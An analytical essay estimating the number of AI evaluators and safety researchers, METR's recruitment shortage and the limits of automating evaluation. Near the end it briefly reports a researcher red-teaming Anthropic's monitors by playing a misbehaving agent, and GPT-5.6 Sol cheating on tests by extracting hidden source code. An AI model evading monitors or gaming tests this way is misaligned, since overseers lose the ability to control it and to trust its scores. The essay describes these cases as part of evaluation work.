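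The survey lists only three organisations under evaluation: UK AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together they have 100, about 16% of the survey's technical total. The true share is probably higher, because the author put each organisation in a single category. The author counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability and all 15 of OpenAI's under the safety of language models, so the evaluation total leaves out Anthropic's red team and OpenAI's Preparedness team.

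The survey's individual numbers are rough as well. UK AISI had about 100 technical experts six months later, about twice the survey's count, probably because the author missed some rather than because the institute doubled in half a year. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. A reader from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that his group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many academics work on safety without using the name. EA Crux Project also cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at AI companies and universities.

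Job boards can be unreliable for counting staff. One board's copy of METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) lists METR as having five employees, when it had at least 30. The same page shows that the vacancy was posted on 10 March and was still listed on 12 June. METR may have struggled to fill the job, or it may have been recruiting several people through the same advert.

Author lists show who worked on a project, but not how much time they gave it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 contributors, nearly a third of METR's staff that summer. Other METR employees were working inside Anthropic at the time, so counting authors would badly understate METR's size. At a large company, counting contributors would overstate the number of evaluators. OpenAI credited about 60 employees with trying to break GPT-4,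 and most of them had other jobs.

### Adding up the published headcounts

Employers' own figures remain the best evidence. The table gives the latest usable figure for each organisation that has published one for its evaluation staff, or for a group that includes them. Where an employer lists technical staff separately, the figure covers only them.

| Employer | Number | Date | Who it covers | Source |
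|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 | November 2026 | Technical staff | AISI |
| METR | 25 | 2026 | Technical staff, without leaders | METR |
| Apollo Research | 20 | December 2024 | All staff, if nobody had left | Apollo Research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | 15 | December 2025 | Researchers | Graham |
| Google DeepMind | 30–50 | 2024 | AGI alignment and frontier safety staff | Google DeepMind |
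| Total | 190–210 | | | |

This total is a minimum. It excludes OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and CAISI, which all test models but have not published how many people do this work. CAISI alone could add a few dozen people. Apollo's figure is two years old and predates its American offices. Besides its Frontier Red Team, Anthropic has red-teamers in the group that builds its safeguards and uses dozens of contractors.

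The total of 190 also overcounts evaluators, since it includes Google DeepMind's alignment researchers and Apollo's governance staff. UK AISI's technical staff include people who study persuasion or criminal misuse, and some of METR's researchers have measured how AI affects programmers' productivity. The number of people who could test a new model for weapons knowledge next week is probably much smaller.

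The total depends more on who counts as an evaluator than on any of these errors. Including the 150 researchers at Alice, the commercial testing company, most of whom work on ordinary products, would raise it to between 340 and 360. Several hundred salaried evaluators and red-teamers worldwide is a reasonable guess, but the published figures don't support anything more precise.

### Do fewer than 200 people work on AI safety?

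A much smaller estimate reached a wider public through *The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in cinemas in March 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeated the film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 on AI safety. According to Particle.news' *The AI Doc Opens, Posing a Stark Question About Raising Kids*, Business Insider described the second group as working on "alignment and safety" and attributed the figure to the film.

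The five headcounts in the table already total about 200, and they leave out most of the field, including all university researchers, everyone at OpenAI, and almost all of the people who study the inner workings of models. The 2025 survey, which probably undercounts, found three times as many people in technical safety research alone. The film's figure is therefore wrong if "AI safety" has its usual meaning. It might be right for a narrower group, such as researchers trying to control systems far more capable than today's, but the articles that repeat the figure do not define it that way.

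The film is right that the two groups are very unequal in size. Its figure of 20,000 for the larger group is harder to check, but if it is correct, that group outnumbers the survey's 1,100 safety workers by about 18 to 1. The film's own numbers give a ratio of at least 100 to 1.

### What employers mean by a shortage

When a Business Insider reporter visited METR's office in July 2026, Barnes said that METR lacked researchers, not money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, reports that she would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the lack of people already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally, and that he would be very happy to see the field grow tenfold.

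Employers have a reason to say this, since it draws attention to their vacancies, but METR's finances support Barnes's claim. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that AVERI, a new nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including all costs. At that rate, METR could double its staff of 35 for about $16 million a year. It announced $71 million in new commitments weeks after the interview.

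Demand also exceeds what existing teams can meet. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement attributed to Barnes that independent evaluators and AI companies' safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced". They were struggling to build tests fast enough, answer all of developers' safety claims, and run every assessment that companies and governments requested.

New laws could greatly increase demand for evaluators. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a Massachusetts bill that would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If it applied to one model at each of the five AI developers that signed the White House Accord, evaluators would have to do 15 risk evaluations and five audits each year. METR had completed about ten reports and reviews in 2026 by early November.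 Irwin found that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many of its supporters realise.

Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Transformer they were drafting a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until private auditors had the capacity. This would help only if the government could hire auditors, and it has had at least as much trouble hiring as METR has.

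The New York Times called recruitment a challenge for UK AISI, which can't match developers' pay, but its technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and March 2026. Lower pay has probably limited the institute's overall size less than its ability to hire and keep certain people, mostly senior ones.

### Why experienced evaluators are hard to hire

The best-supported explanation is that too few people can lead evaluation research. In March 2026 METR was recruiting researchers for its work on capabilities and on monitoring, but for propensity evaluations it wanted to hire a leader before any researchers. That leader has to judge other people's work on a range of problems, notice early when something is going wrong, and know when to insist on rigour and when to publish. People usually learn this by running research projects, and propensity evaluation barely existed as a separate job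 before 2025, so few people had run projects in it.

METR's pay offers fit this explanation. One version of its research advert offered $250,000 to $450,000 and said METR was open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. An employer with plenty of good candidates for its senior jobs has little reason to offer that. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about company governance. Many of them already work for the companies that auditors would examine.

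Competition from developers is probably the main reason METR can't simply hire the leaders it needs. Chris Painter, its president, told Business Insider that METR pays close to what the companies do but doesn't offer shares. He thought more AI company employees might be willing to move once there was a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, part of the shortage comes from uncertainty about whether the work will last and have any force, and money alone would not fix that.

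Anthropic's stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 could make it easier or harder for nonprofits to compete with developers for researchers. Researchers who can sell their shares can more easily afford to take a job that doesn't offer any. But the listing also shows people choosing between a developer and a nonprofit how much the shares can be worth.

Rules on shares, citizenship and security clearance clearly affect government hiring but have little effect on METR's. Hogarth, a technology investor, told The New York Times that selling his Anthropic stake was not a trivial decision because he had a mortgage, and most researchers have less money than he does. Citizenship and residence rules exclude qualified people from some posts at CAISI and UK AISI, whatever the salary.

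Nationality can't explain much of METR's difficulty in finding senior researchers, because in December 2023 METR could sponsor US visas for its engineering jobs and most of its other vacancies, though not for research assistants. METR's rules on conflicts of interest might deter some candidates with large holdings in AI companies, but neither Barnes nor Painter gave that as a reason.

The remaining explanation is that employers reject many people who could learn to do the work. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR cited "strong interest from candidates" and said it had hired excellent researchers, including some from top doctoral programmes. Barnes told Business Insider about the shortage only weeks after that period ended. Both accounts can be true if many people apply but few pass METR's work tests, interviews and trial.

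METR's report gives neither application numbers nor acceptance rates, which would help show how selective it is. A low acceptance rate could mean that the standard is very high or that hundreds of unsuitable people applied, particularly as METR had encouraged candidates to apply even if they were unsure that they would fit. A better measure would be the number of applicants who passed the work test but received no offer.

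High standards make some sense for a team of 35. Each inexperienced recruit needs help from a senior researcher, who then has less time for evaluations, and a mistake in a published result could damage METR's reputation. METR previously said that whether it took on auditing would depend partly on finding people without taking effort away from its main research. But if every evaluator hires only people who need little supervision, the supply of experienced people grows slowly. A graduate with good programming skills may therefore find it very hard to enter the field even while METR's leaders truthfully describe a shortage. Larger organisations such as UK AISI and Accenture can train beginners more easily because they can spread the supervision over more staff.

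METR has found some recruits who needed less of this by hiring its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time. It had already seen their work, so hiring them was less risky than hiring strangers.

### Does METR take people from other safety work?

Some people in AI safety have instead complained that METR has too many of the field's good people. In an online discussion, Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before they joined. She said she keeps track of this because she does not want to pull people away from other good work.

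Another participant disagreed and named Barnes and 13 other METR employees who had been around the AI safety community for years as researchers, grantmakers, organisers or student fellows. The participant thought most of them would probably be working on another safety project if METR did not exist.

Barnes went through the list and noted that METR had hired one of them straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science, and that several others had worked on policy or grants. She accepted that her wording had been too broad and limited her claim to technical people. The critic answered that people who can start organisations, manage them or explain the issues to the public were also scarce, and were worth more at the margin than technical researchers.

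Barnes and her critic could both be right, because she counted previous full-time technical jobs and the critic counted people who cared about the subject and might have contributed in some other way. The critic's measure is closer to what matters, which is what METR's staff would have done otherwise, but nobody can observe that. It is also hard to call METR's hiring a drain unless evaluation is less valuable than the work it displaced. One participant did think it was less valuable, arguing that many people had joined developers and evaluators to work on safety frameworks that had not lived up to expectations.

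Participants agreed more about the developers. Barnes listed 30 people at Anthropic who had years of experience in technical safety work elsewhere, though she expected to be wrong about one or two. Another participant thought Anthropic had a massive negative effect on the supply of such people and Google DeepMind had a moderate one, partly offset because many researchers prefer to live in London. Barnes also suggested that UK AISI was a lot larger than METR or Apollo. METR has only 35 employees, so it can't account for much of a shortage that also affects governments and larger nonprofits.

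### Can AI agents do the evaluators' work?

Evaluators have already automated much of the work of running tests. METR built Hawk, a platform that runs evaluations in the cloud on a very large scale, and made it free for others to use. At least one government unit uses it. CAISI and OpenAI have also automated some of their red-teaming. A small team can therefore produce far more results than in 2023, when researchers often set up and watched each attempt themselves.

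Designing a good evaluation has been harder to automate. In November 2026 METR published the results of a test in which models proposed new evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the researchers did not consider any of the proposals useful. But METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

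These two results could both be true, because a competent proposal might still not be worth using if it measured something that existing tests already cover. The researchers also know which questions about a model remain unanswered, while a model writing a proposal would have to work that out. The test is small and depends on the judgement of people whose jobs are at stake. However, METR's staff have argued publicly that they have too much work, so they have little to gain from marking the models down.

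Automated red-teaming works well when a program can check whether an attack succeeded. But when METR studied AI agents inside four companies, it found that the agents were much weaker at tasks requiring strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. A METR researcher playing a misbehaving AI agent at Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The researcher concluded that the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Current models do their difficult reasoning in text that a monitor can read, so it would be very hard for them to repeat the attack, and Anthropic needed a person to find the weakness.

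More capable models also create work for people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated repeatedly when METR tested it in June 2026, in some cases by extracting hidden source code to find the answer. An automated scorer may record that as a success, so someone has to read what the model did before anyone can trust the score. Software can pick out suspicious runs, but it often misjudges them, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. METR's newest tests also include tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones, so measuring how well a skilled person would do is more expensive.

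So far, AI agents have reduced the number of people needed to run a given set of tests, and evaluators have used the time saved to run more tests. In August 2026, METR was still advertising for someone to run its evaluations. The repetitive work that beginners could do is the easiest to automate, so this small field might hire even fewer beginners and have fewer experienced people later. If models become good at proposing evaluations, METR will have many more proposals to choose from, and it will need more time from senior researchers, who are already in short supply there, to choose well.
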